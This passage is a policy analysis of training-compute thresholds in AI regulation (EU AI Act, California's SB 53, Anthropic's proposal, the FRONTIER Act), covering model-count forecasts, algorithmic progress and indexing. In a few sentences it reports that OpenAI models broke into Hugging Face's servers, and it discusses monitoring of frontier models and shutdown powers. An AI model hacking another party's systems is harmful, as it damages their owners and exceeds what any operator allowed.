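More models exceed a given threshold over time because compute gets cheaper and budgets grow. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. They cite a finding that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a 10^25 FLOP run would cost a little over $3 million by December 2026, which many more companies could afford.

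These additional models may be dangerous. A competent developer gets a better model from 10^25 FLOP today than anyone could have in 2024. If the threshold marked a dangerous level of ability in 2024, most general-purpose models above it are dangerous now, and the law should cover them. Covering them is an error if legislators chose a low number as a precaution and the feared abilities turned out to need more compute, or if society has since built good defences. It is also an error in the view of anyone who thinks the law should cover only the leading models.

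Other models cross the threshold because their developers use compute for something unrelated to the main dangers. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. They can produce convincing fake footage but are of little use for breaking into computers. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) adds that multilingual models tend to need more compute for each language. A law can therefore capture more video generators and mediocre chatbots each year while more models with real hacking skills fall below its threshold, and no single new threshold would correct both errors.

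### How many models cross the thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed training-compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. They project developers' annual training compute, divide it among models of different sizes according to past patterns, and count the models above each threshold. Their median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, and 81 models above 10^26 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. They expect each year to add more newly covered models than the year before, and warn that this could strain governments' capacity to enforce the rules and burden a growing number of developers.

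Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models estimated to have taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Another 22 are probably below that level, but Epoch AI cannot rule out that they exceed it. Of the 25 listed models with numerical estimates, only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26 FLOP. To reach the median forecast for 2028, the number of models at or above 10^25 FLOP would have to increase fivefold in about three and a half years.

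Even this count is uncertain, because many developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates it for some models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. Nine of the 25 numerical estimates are below 2 × 10^25, close enough to the threshold that an error of this size could put a model on the wrong side.

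Algorithmic progress makes benchmark scores a less reliable basis for estimating training compute. A newer model can reach the same score with less compute, so an estimate based on its score can be too high. For this reason, Epoch AI did not use benchmark scores to estimate the compute behind Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. As training methods improve, outsiders find it harder to tell which models a threshold should cover, and regulators have to rely more on what developers tell them.

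A separate projection, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), covers only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or the best of their time. It first estimates the size of each year's largest training run from hardware spending, computing power per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum roughly as it was between 2010 and 2024. Finally, it samples models from that distribution and counts those above each threshold.

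| Source | Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, list | Mid-2025 | 33, and possibly 22 more | 2 with numerical estimates |
| Epoch AI, projection | Start of 2027 | | About 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
| Epoch AI, projection | 2030 | | 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |

The lowest scenario for 2030 assumes that investment stops growing once companies finish the computing clusters already under construction. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP still reaches 61, because models keep accumulating above a fixed threshold even when the frontier stops advancing.

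In the median scenario, most of the 235 models are far behind the leaders. Only 11 new models in 2030 are projected to use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. A law meant to track the frontier would then apply mostly to models well behind it.

The burden may grow more slowly than the number of models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from about a dozen developers, and many duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only once per company. The revenue test in the three American states also exempts small developers from the heaviest requirements.

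Both forecasts also rely on past growth in training runs. According to Sam McCandlish's disclosure, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If other leading developers put their additional compute into experiments and running models for customers, fewer models than expected will cross 10^26. The American laws would then cover fewer ordinary models but also miss more of the best ones.

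### The critics' premises

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) makes the critics' most detailed case, concluding that thresholds in their current form are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker is a computer scientist who headed the research lab of Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses. A threshold works only if compute indicates capability, capability indicates danger, and somebody knows which amount of compute to choose. Hooker disputes that these three conditions hold, and also doubts that developers will count their compute honestly and that any fixed threshold can last.

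Hooker points to small models that are more capable than much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, a growing number of large models scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters. Hooker attributes much of this to cleaner training data and better refinement after pretraining.

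These comparisons use parameters, which exaggerates the difference in compute. Falcon 180B has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but Meta trained its model on far more text. By the standard approximation, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training Llama took about 7.2 × 10^23, roughly a fivefold difference. Both models are below the EU's threshold. The example shows that more compute does not guarantee a better model, but it is weak evidence on whether a model below the threshold can match the leading models.

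Cohere's primer, which draws on Hooker's essay, argues that a model's danger depends on more than its capability. The training data may contain hate speech or sensitive information, and safety training may reduce the risk. The same language model is also more dangerous when it summarizes hospital patients' notes than when it searches a historical archive. The primer compares using a compute threshold to judging the risk of electricity by wattage, without considering whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

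This objection is strong for harms from careless use but weaker for the catastrophic risks SB 53 addresses, because a person who wants help with a weapon chooses the setting and may try to remove the safeguards. Heim and Koessler also agree that most rules for AI should not depend on training compute. They would deal with discrimination through rules on hiring or education, and with copyright and privacy through duties for all general-purpose models, as the AI Act does.

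The choice of number is harder to defend. Hooker writes that no government has justified 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over a higher or lower figure, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. The first claim is slightly too harsh, since Cohere cites the European Commission's explanation that models above 10^25 were the most advanced of their day and not yet well understood. That explanation is a reason for caution about unfamiliar models, but it isn't evidence that danger begins at 10^25, and it applies less each year as researchers learn more about models of that size.

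Hooker also invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Vague rules for counting operations would let developers choose the method that gives the lowest total. Cohere raises a similar problem with applications that pass a request through several models in turn. Adding up the models' training compute may overstate the application's danger, while counting each model separately may understate it.

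In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, policy writer Dean Ball argues that a compute threshold gives AI developers another reason to use less compute, which they already want to do because it is one of their largest costs. He contrasts them with American banks, which face stricter rules if they have more capital but generally want to grow anyway. Some methods of building models need hardly any compute. The Japanese company Sakana AI, for example, merged existing open models into one that scored better than any of them, without training a new model from scratch.

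*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. It adds that developers can stay below a threshold by using distillation or building on existing models. Critics also say developers can get around a threshold by having models reason longer at run time, refining them after pretraining, or spreading training across several data centres.

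Ball concludes that regulators face a dilemma. If they raise the threshold as training runs grow, the law covers only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. Ball thinks this would add little safety, because the largest companies already test their models thoroughly. If regulators leave the threshold unchanged, cheaper compute will eventually bring much of the industry under government oversight, at great cost, to prevent harms that have not yet appeared.

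Both sides of the dilemma look different in 2026. The models that broke into Hugging Face's servers came from OpenAI, one of the large companies whose testing Ball trusted, so overseeing the leading companies has some value. The law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP also does not yet cover much of the industry. Ball's point about smaller companies remains the strongest, because neither raising the threshold nor keeping it would cover a model that reached a dangerous ability with little training compute.

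In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball concedes that compute thresholds suited the temporary purpose of getting the four or so largest American developers to tell the government about their plans. He and the defenders therefore disagree partly about how much a threshold should do.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with a model's loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They nevertheless criticize Hooker's essay for lacking nuance about what thresholds can and should do and for describing the existing laws inaccurately.

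The defence of thresholds depends on limiting what they trigger. Because training compute is a crude measure, exceeding a threshold should lead only to inexpensive, provisional duties, and expensive or permanent ones should require better evidence. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model, assess its risks and take a few precautions, such as protecting it from theft. The results would then determine which further measures the developer must take and which precautions it may drop.

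Other fields of law also use simple thresholds as an initial filter. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a pollutant exceeds a certain concentration, and carries out a thorough risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. The number of users does not prove that a platform is harmful, but regulators can use it to decide which platforms to examine.

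A first filter can also save regulators a great deal of work. Epoch AI's database has more than 3,700 models, including historical ones. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP leaves 33, or 55 (about 1.5%) with the uncertain cases. Regulators can then reserve expensive capability tests for those models.

Testing models after they cross the threshold answers most complaints about overinclusion. If the threshold captures a harmless model, the tests can show this, and the developer has lost some time and money. The EU's procedure for rebutting the presumption follows this pattern. The three American states have no such procedure, but most of the duties they impose are to publish and report information, which Heim and Koessler consider a suitable consequence of crossing a compute threshold.

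Using the threshold only to trigger later tests does not answer the complaint that it misses dangerous models. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nothing prompts those tests, so nobody discovers the mistake until the model does harm or someone examines it for another reason. Better algorithms cause this kind of error. Only the EU can designate such a model, and its officials must learn about the model in time to do so. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mentions a proposal to also monitor large uses of compute below the threshold. The proposal is meant to expose developers who split up their training runs, but it might also alert regulators to unusually efficient training.

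A first filter therefore has to be low enough to catch nearly all dangerous models, even if it also catches many harmless ones. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The EU's threshold covered models at the frontier, and the American one covered only models beyond it. Heim and Koessler considered a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP very cautious, with the widest margin of safety but also the greatest chance of burdening harmless models.

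A low threshold soon covers many models. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, only two models had exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time of writing. The article describes thresholds well below the frontier as unwarranted because smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks. That judgment needs revisiting whenever better methods let models trained with less compute match the abilities of older models trained with more.

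Algorithmic progress alone does not push any model over a fixed threshold. It brings more developers under regulation only if regulators lower the threshold to keep up, because smaller companies can then reach it. Heim and Koessler therefore see greater efficiency as a reason to lower the threshold, so that it still covers models with the same abilities, but also as a reason to raise it to spare smaller developers.

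### Who reaches a new capability first

Defenders also make an argument that does not require the threshold to track a fixed level of ability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published when GPT-4 was still a leading model, points out that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. New dangers would therefore probably appear first in the largest training runs, which a high threshold would cover.

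Pilz and colleagues explain why better methods need not change this. In their model, a developer invests i dollars in training and gets b operations, depending on the price of hardware: b = f_h(i). Those operations produce a model with performance p, depending on the quality of the algorithms: p = f_a(b). Together:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same money also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. Since the largest investors benefit too, they can keep their lead and reach new capabilities first, even as others catch up with earlier ones.

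For example, suppose that the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, that three developers always train with 1.1 × 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP, and that algorithms become three times more efficient every year. The largest developer has just reached a dangerous capability. The second needs an elevenfold efficiency gain to match it, which takes about 2.2 years, and the smallest gets there after about 4.3 years. By then, the same gains have made the largest developer's compute more than a hundred times as effective, so its models may have abilities that no other developer's models have. The threshold covers the first model with each new capability, but it never covers the two smaller developers, even after they reach the dangerous capability.

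Catching a dangerous capability when it first appears is valuable to regulators because it gives them time. Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to tell governments about such capabilities early, so that society can prepare before the capabilities spread. Software companies could use the best models to find and repair security flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Preparation may be harder in biology, since even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly weaker one.

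The simple version of the model assumes that budgets stay constant, that all developers have the same methods and that they use only models they train themselves. The first two assumptions understate the advantage of leading developers. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 by 2023, and leading developers now keep many of their methods secret. The third assumption fails when a company publishes a model's parameters or a spy steals them. This reduces the leaders' advantage because others gain the capability at once, without another training run to which a threshold could apply.

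The leaders may also lose their advantage when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs have recognized more than 99% of handwritten digits since the early 2000s, so better methods now mostly help weaker programs. Some dangerous skills could have a similar ceiling. Once a model can give complete and correct instructions for making a particular weapon, a better model adds little, and a lead in general ability offers no protection against that skill.

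McCandlish's report of frontier models below 10^26 FLOP directly tests whether high thresholds catch new capabilities. Anthropic is a well-resourced developer, so the report fits Pilz and colleagues' claim that such developers reach new capabilities first. But it contradicts the further assumption that they do so in training runs above the American threshold. The secret methods that help a leader stay ahead give it a higher f_a than everyone else. It can therefore reach a new level of performance with a smaller b, which can keep its best models below the threshold.

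Grok-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released at nearly the same time in 2025, had similar capabilities but used very different amounts of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 13 times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took about 3.4 × 10^25. The estimate for Claude is rough, but its whole range, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, lies at or below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A law with that threshold would have covered Grok-3 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Claude's developer used compute more efficiently.

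The argument that new capabilities first appear in models above the threshold is stronger at 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, which Pilz and colleagues identify as the first model above that level, showed new abilities in mathematics and programming. At least some of the 2026 Claude models probably exceed it too. No developer has yet disclosed advancing the frontier with less compute than that.

Part of the argument for a threshold of 10^26 operations still holds because the American laws that use it also regulate companies. Once a developer has trained one model above the threshold, its company-wide duties can cover dangers that first appear in a smaller model.

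The faster catch-up progress is, the less time an early warning gives. If the compute needed for a capability falls 2.7-fold a year, the estimate from text prediction, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can match that capability after about 28 months. The delay is about 15 months at sixfold a year and 10 months at 16-fold, MIRI's median. These figures assume that the necessary methods become public or that others rediscover them. The delay starts when the leader finishes training, so any time the leader takes to recognize the capability and tell the government leaves less time to prepare.

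## Lowering the threshold or indexing it to algorithmic progress

The simplest response to algorithmic progress is to keep counting training compute and change the threshold. Legislators can cut the threshold once, as the AI company Anthropic proposes for the United States. They can lower it repeatedly by a schedule or formula, which is called downward indexing. Or they can set it as a fraction of the largest training run to date. This frontier-relative threshold rises as developers train with more compute. Because indexed and frontier-relative thresholds normally move in opposite directions, legislators have to decide which models the law is meant to cover before choosing between them.

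### A fixed level of danger or the best models of the day

If a law is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, its compute threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, in line with the drift formula.

Now suppose that the law should cover only models close to the best ones. Let A(t) be the efficiency of current algorithms relative to a base year, C_max(t) the compute of the largest run so far, and f a fraction such as one tenth. The law should apply when a run of C operations has at least that fraction of the largest run's effective compute:

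C × A(t) ≥ f × C_max(t) × A(t)

A(t) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving C ≥ f × C_max(t). Improvements that all developers share do not affect this threshold, which depends only on the size of the largest run.

All but one of the options in the table start at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under the table's assumptions, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year, and the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples each year, as Heim and Koessler estimated.

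| Years from now | Unchanged | One-time tenfold cut | Divided by three each year | Frontier-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

After three years, the frontier-relative threshold is more than 1,700 times as high as the indexed one, so no compromise threshold would serve both aims for long.

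A one-time cut in the threshold offsets past drift, but the drift then resumes. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a tenfold cut offsets 2.1 years of drift. At the sixfold rate estimated from benchmark scores, it offsets less than 16 months. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP dates from President Biden's order of October 2023. If it marked the right level of performance then, threefold annual progress has since reduced the compute needed for that performance to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Cutting the threshold to 10^25 would recover only about two thirds of the drift on a logarithmic scale.

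Under a frontier-relative threshold, A(t) cancels only if the developers being compared have the same methods, and leading developers keep many of theirs secret. A threshold of one tenth of Grok-3's estimated compute, for example, would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would probably have left out the similarly capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One company's unusually large run can therefore exempt its more efficient competitors. A regulator would also have to know how much compute the largest run used, and many developers no longer publish their training compute.

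A frontier-relative threshold appeals to people who want to regulate only the leaders because it covers few models. Set at one tenth of frontier training compute, it would cover only 11 of the notable models released in 2030, according to Epoch AI's median projection.

### Two readings of Article 51(3)

The EU's AI Act contains language supporting both aims. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those at least as great as the ones "recorded" in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Read together, these provisions favor a relative threshold. GPT-4 was among the most advanced models in 2023, but it is now far behind GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale, so a threshold that still covers it is arguably too low. On this reading, the Commission should raise the threshold as the frontier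 advances.

The case for lowering the threshold starts from the examples in Article 51(3). "Algorithmic improvements" reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a threshold adjusted for them alone would fall. The other example, "increased hardware efficiency", is more ambiguous. Cheaper computation lets more developers exceed a fixed threshold, which could be a reason to raise the threshold, but it also puts dangerous capabilities within reach of more developers. The Act's definition of systemic risk also supports a lower threshold, because it refers to effects on public health, safety, security and fundamental rights, which do not depend on whether a better model exists.

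Whether the threshold should fall depends on how the word "recorded" is interpreted. If it refers to the most advanced models at the time of assessment, the standard rises every year. If it includes capabilities that the most advanced models had when the Act entered into force, a model that matches them still qualifies, and the threshold should fall. The Commission's 2024 Q&A ties systemic risk to the most advanced models at any given time, which makes the first interpretation more likely to prevail.

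Even that interpretation does not justify a large increase now. By raising the threshold to 10^26, the Commission would remove the presumption of systemic risk from the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with less compute, even though they fit the definition of high-impact capabilities exactly. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models has to be low enough to include the most efficient of them, so it could even fall if leading developers improved their methods faster than they enlarged their training runs.

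The Commission could raise the threshold and then designate efficient frontier models individually, but it would lose the automatic notification that now helps it find them. But if it keeps the threshold at 10^25, providers of outdated models must keep complying or persuade the Commission to release them. The Act treats such releases as exceptional, so the procedure is poorly suited to dozens of ageing models. A simplified procedure for models well behind the frontier would solve that problem without exempting new ones.

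### Dividing the EU threshold by three each year

An index for a fixed level of danger needs a starting number, a date and a rate. Dividing by three each year corresponds to a halving time of about 7.6 months, close to the central estimate from text prediction:

threshold after t years = 10^25 / 3^t

The cost of a training run at each level shows who could afford one. Nvidia's H100, a widely rented chip, is rated at about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. If a run achieves 40% of that speed, one chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, and 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the run costs about $21 million.

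Developers who use newer chips or less precise arithmetic pay less per operation. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate, adjusted for the falling price of computing power, is only about $3 million for the same run. The table uses both figures as a range and keeps prices at today's level.

| Years from now | Threshold (FLOP) | H100 chip-hours | Cost of the run | A known model above this level but below the previous one |
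|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 7 million | $3–21 million | |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | $1–7 million | Falcon 180B |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 780,000 | $0.3–2.3 million | Google's PaLM (2022) |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 260,000 | $0.1–0.8 million | Llama-3 8B |

These figures cover one successful run. Salaries, data and failed experiments can cost much more, so a developer with $800,000 might not be able to produce a competitive model. But hardware will keep getting cheaper. If computing power per dollar continues to double every 2.1 years, a run at the indexed threshold in three years will cost about one-seventieth of what a run at 10^25 FLOP costs today. The index accounts for a factor of 27, and cheaper hardware accounts for the rest.

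Nobody has a complete list of developers at these levels, but older counts allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, from about a dozen developers, and an earlier count found more than 200 models above 10^23. If the number of models rises smoothly between those levels, there were about 80 above 1.1 × 10^24 and 120 above 3.7 × 10^23. At the same ratio of models to developers, the EU would cover nearly 30 developers at the two-year level and about 45 at the three-year level. The true numbers are probably higher, because small developers tend to have fewer models each and many companies have trained new models since those counts.

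An indexed threshold also covers old models that used compute inefficiently. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, slightly more than the three-year threshold, although much smaller models have since outperformed it. The formula assumes that developers use current methods, which isn't true of models they have already trained. A sensible index would therefore apply each reduction only to models whose training starts after it.

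In the EU, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose. An index that divided the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP by three each year would reach that level in a little over four years. By then, nearly every general-purpose model would have the duties that the Act reserves for models with systemic risk. If the Commission adopted an index, it would need to set a floor or an expiry date.

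### Uncertain rates and scale dependence

The most common objection to indexing is that nobody knows the right rate. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year, and an error in the rate compounds every year. If a threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and falls threefold a year while algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of a, then after t years a model trained at the threshold will match the performance that 10^25 × (a/3)^t FLOP would have achieved at the starting date. If the threshold doesn't change, that figure is 10^25 × a^t FLOP.

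| True yearly factor | Performance at an unchanged threshold after three years | Performance at the indexed threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.7 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| 16 | 4.1 × 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^27 |

A perfect index would keep every figure at 10^25. If the true factor is 1.57, as in the small experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website, the index overcorrects about sevenfold, while the unchanged threshold is off by about fourfold. In the other three rows, the unchanged threshold is much further off. The two options are equally far off when a is the square root of 3 (about 1.73), a halving time of about 15 months. If progress is any faster, an index of three comes closer to the original level than no index.

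Most estimates for language models are above that break-even point. Uncertainty about the rate is a better reason to choose a cautious rate and check it often than to leave the threshold unchanged, which is equivalent to indexing it at a rate of zero. Zero is outside nearly every published range. The comparison treats both errors as equally bad, but a legislator who fears needless burdens more than missed models would choose a rate below the central estimate, and one who fears a catastrophe would choose a higher one.

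More accurate averages would not solve the problem of scale dependence. If an innovation saves more compute in large runs than in small ones, the index should lower the threshold more slowly as the threshold falls. With the 13-month halving time derived from Forethought's figures at a constant 10^18 FLOP, the EU's threshold would fall only to about 1.5 × 10^24 in three years, four times the level in the worked example. Because 10^18 FLOP is far below any threshold, the right level is probably between the two.

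For the same reason, the EU and the American states should not simply adopt the same percentage reduction. The higher threshold might need to fall faster, unless progress from better data offsets the difference. Until someone measures these effects at the relevant scales, a regulator could use one modest rate for a year or two and then replace it with a rate based on new models.

### Anthropic's proposal for large developers

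Anthropic (2026) recommends combining a lower compute threshold with a test of company size. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. The framework does not index it to algorithmic progress, but Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall and that a capability threshold may then make sense.

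Anthropic's proposal would affect only companies that meet its size test, and for them a lower compute threshold would mainly bring more of their models under the law. A small company would have no duties under the proposal, however much compute it used, whereas SB 53 gives small companies some light duties above 10^26 FLOP. But the proposal would cover a company with little revenue and a very large research budget, such as a well-funded laboratory with no product, which SB 53 does not treat as a large developer.

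The duties are also much stricter than California's. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and a strong security programme. It would also let the government block or deter the deployment of dangerous models, with civil penalties tied to global revenue that rise with repeated violations. The choice of 10^25 therefore matters more than it would in a law that only requires companies to publish reports.

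In October 2026, a draft federal bill by Anthropic circulated in Congress. The technology investor David Sacks objected that 10^25 FLOP might no longer be the frontier and that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

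Sacks assumes a relative aim, and if that is the aim, his objection has some force. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs perhaps $3 million to $21 million, which many start-ups can raise. But a start-up would have to grow much larger to meet the size test in the June framework, so a bill that kept the test would not soon cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed revenue figure would cover more companies as the industry grows, but legislators could prevent this by indexing the figure upward.

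*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates, by contrast, objected that the same draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Their objection shows that a lower threshold can bring more models under a law without making the law stronger, because its strength also depends on what the authorities are allowed to do once a model is covered.

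The main weakness of any test based on company size is that smaller developers can also produce dangerous models. If a legislator lowers the threshold because capabilities are becoming cheap to develop, exempting small companies leaves out many of the developers that can now afford to develop them. The exemption makes more sense if the aim is to detect new capabilities when leading companies first reach them.

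### Reform in California and Washington

California's recommendations of November 2026 would change the scope of its law without relying mainly on a new compute threshold. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. The Governor's announcement also proposes authority to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

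A standard for all AI companies would cover efficient models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The legislature would still need to distinguish between companies, because it can hardly demand the same testing from a leading developer and a five-person start-up. It could keep a compute threshold for this, with light duties for every company and heavier ones above the threshold. An error in setting the threshold would then matter less, because models below it would still be subject to the light duties.

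Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation. This would make SB 53 apply earlier in a model's development, but not to smaller models. If the threshold for frontier models stayed at 10^26 FLOP, an efficient model trained with less compute could break into another company's servers without being subject to the monitoring requirement.

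*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. It says legislators risk entrenching ineffective rules if they act too early and leaving society exposed if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making developers disclose evidence about risks.

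This gives California a reason to lower the threshold before anyone knows exactly how much training compute makes a model dangerous. The law requires transparency reports only for models above 10^26 FLOP, so it produces little evidence about the efficient models whose risks are least certain. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would make such reports mandatory for many more models.

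U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes tiers of duties based on developer size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill's sponsors want uniform national standards to replace differing state rules. If Congress passes such a law and overrides the states' definitions, any threshold that California chooses in 2027 could be short-lived.

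### Burdens and legal certainty

The burden of a lower threshold on a small developer depends on the duties attached to it. SB 53 requires a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue to publish a short report with each new frontier model, listing the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company that can pay for a run of 10^25 FLOP can afford to meet these requirements, and most already publish similar information.

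The EU has no revenue test, so a lower threshold there would be harder on small companies. A provider whose training run cost less than $1 million could face all the systemic-risk duties and a maximum fine of at least €15 million. The Commission could ask less of small providers until an initial test shows a dangerous capability, but exempting them would require an amendment to the Act, not just a change to the threshold.

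When developers plan a training run, they also need to know which rules will apply to it. A published schedule meets this need well. For example, a law could set the threshold at 10^25 for runs starting in 2027 and at 3.3 × 10^24 for those starting in 2028. A frontier-relative threshold is less predictable, because a competitor's secret run can change it. A regulator could solve this by announcing the threshold once a year, but outsiders would still find it hard to check.

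In its yearly advice, California's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a threshold will cover them, how simple the threshold is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A schedule that sets thresholds by date does about as well on all three criteria as the present fixed number. A threshold defined relative to frontier models does poorly on verification, and it does well on the other two only if someone publishes the number in advance.

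Statutes already contain numbers that change by formula. California adjusts its minimum wage each year for consumer price inflation and caps the increase at 3.5%. An indexed compute threshold could have similar limits, such as a maximum yearly reduction and a floor of 10^24 FLOP. But statisticians measure consumer prices every month by an agreed method, while researchers' estimates of algorithmic progress still differ several-fold. For now, a schedule of fixed thresholds would be easier to defend in court than a formula based on a disputed estimate.

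### Who can change each number

In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, but must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council then each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given performance falls by more than 40% in six months, so a threshold based on data from before the procedure would be out of date by the time it took effect.

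The Commission could offset this by adopting several dated reductions in one act. It is less clear whether the Commission could adopt an automatic formula, because Article 51(3) calls for amendments "when necessary" in light of technological developments, and a formula would change the threshold even when no such need arose. A list of thresholds for the next two or three years, with a duty to review them, would fit the text better and give the Parliament and the Council specific figures to object to.

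Before SB 53 passed, California legislators removed from the bill the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope, which would have been the fastest way to update it. Instead, the Department of Technology makes annual recommendations meant to keep the law responsive to new technology, but only the legislature can adopt them.

That choice is defensible, because a lower threshold can impose duties on companies that had no part in the original debate, and elected legislators should arguably take responsibility for that. But it delays any change. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and a bill passed in that year's regular session would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two thirds of each house vote to make it urgent. By then, at threefold progress a year, a run just below 10^26 FLOP will match one that would have taken 9 × 10^26 when SB 53 took effect.

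California may move faster than that. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to act quickly on legislation after taking office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of leading AI models, has urged Governor Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers. Newsom could not change the compute threshold with existing powers, because the statute sets it.

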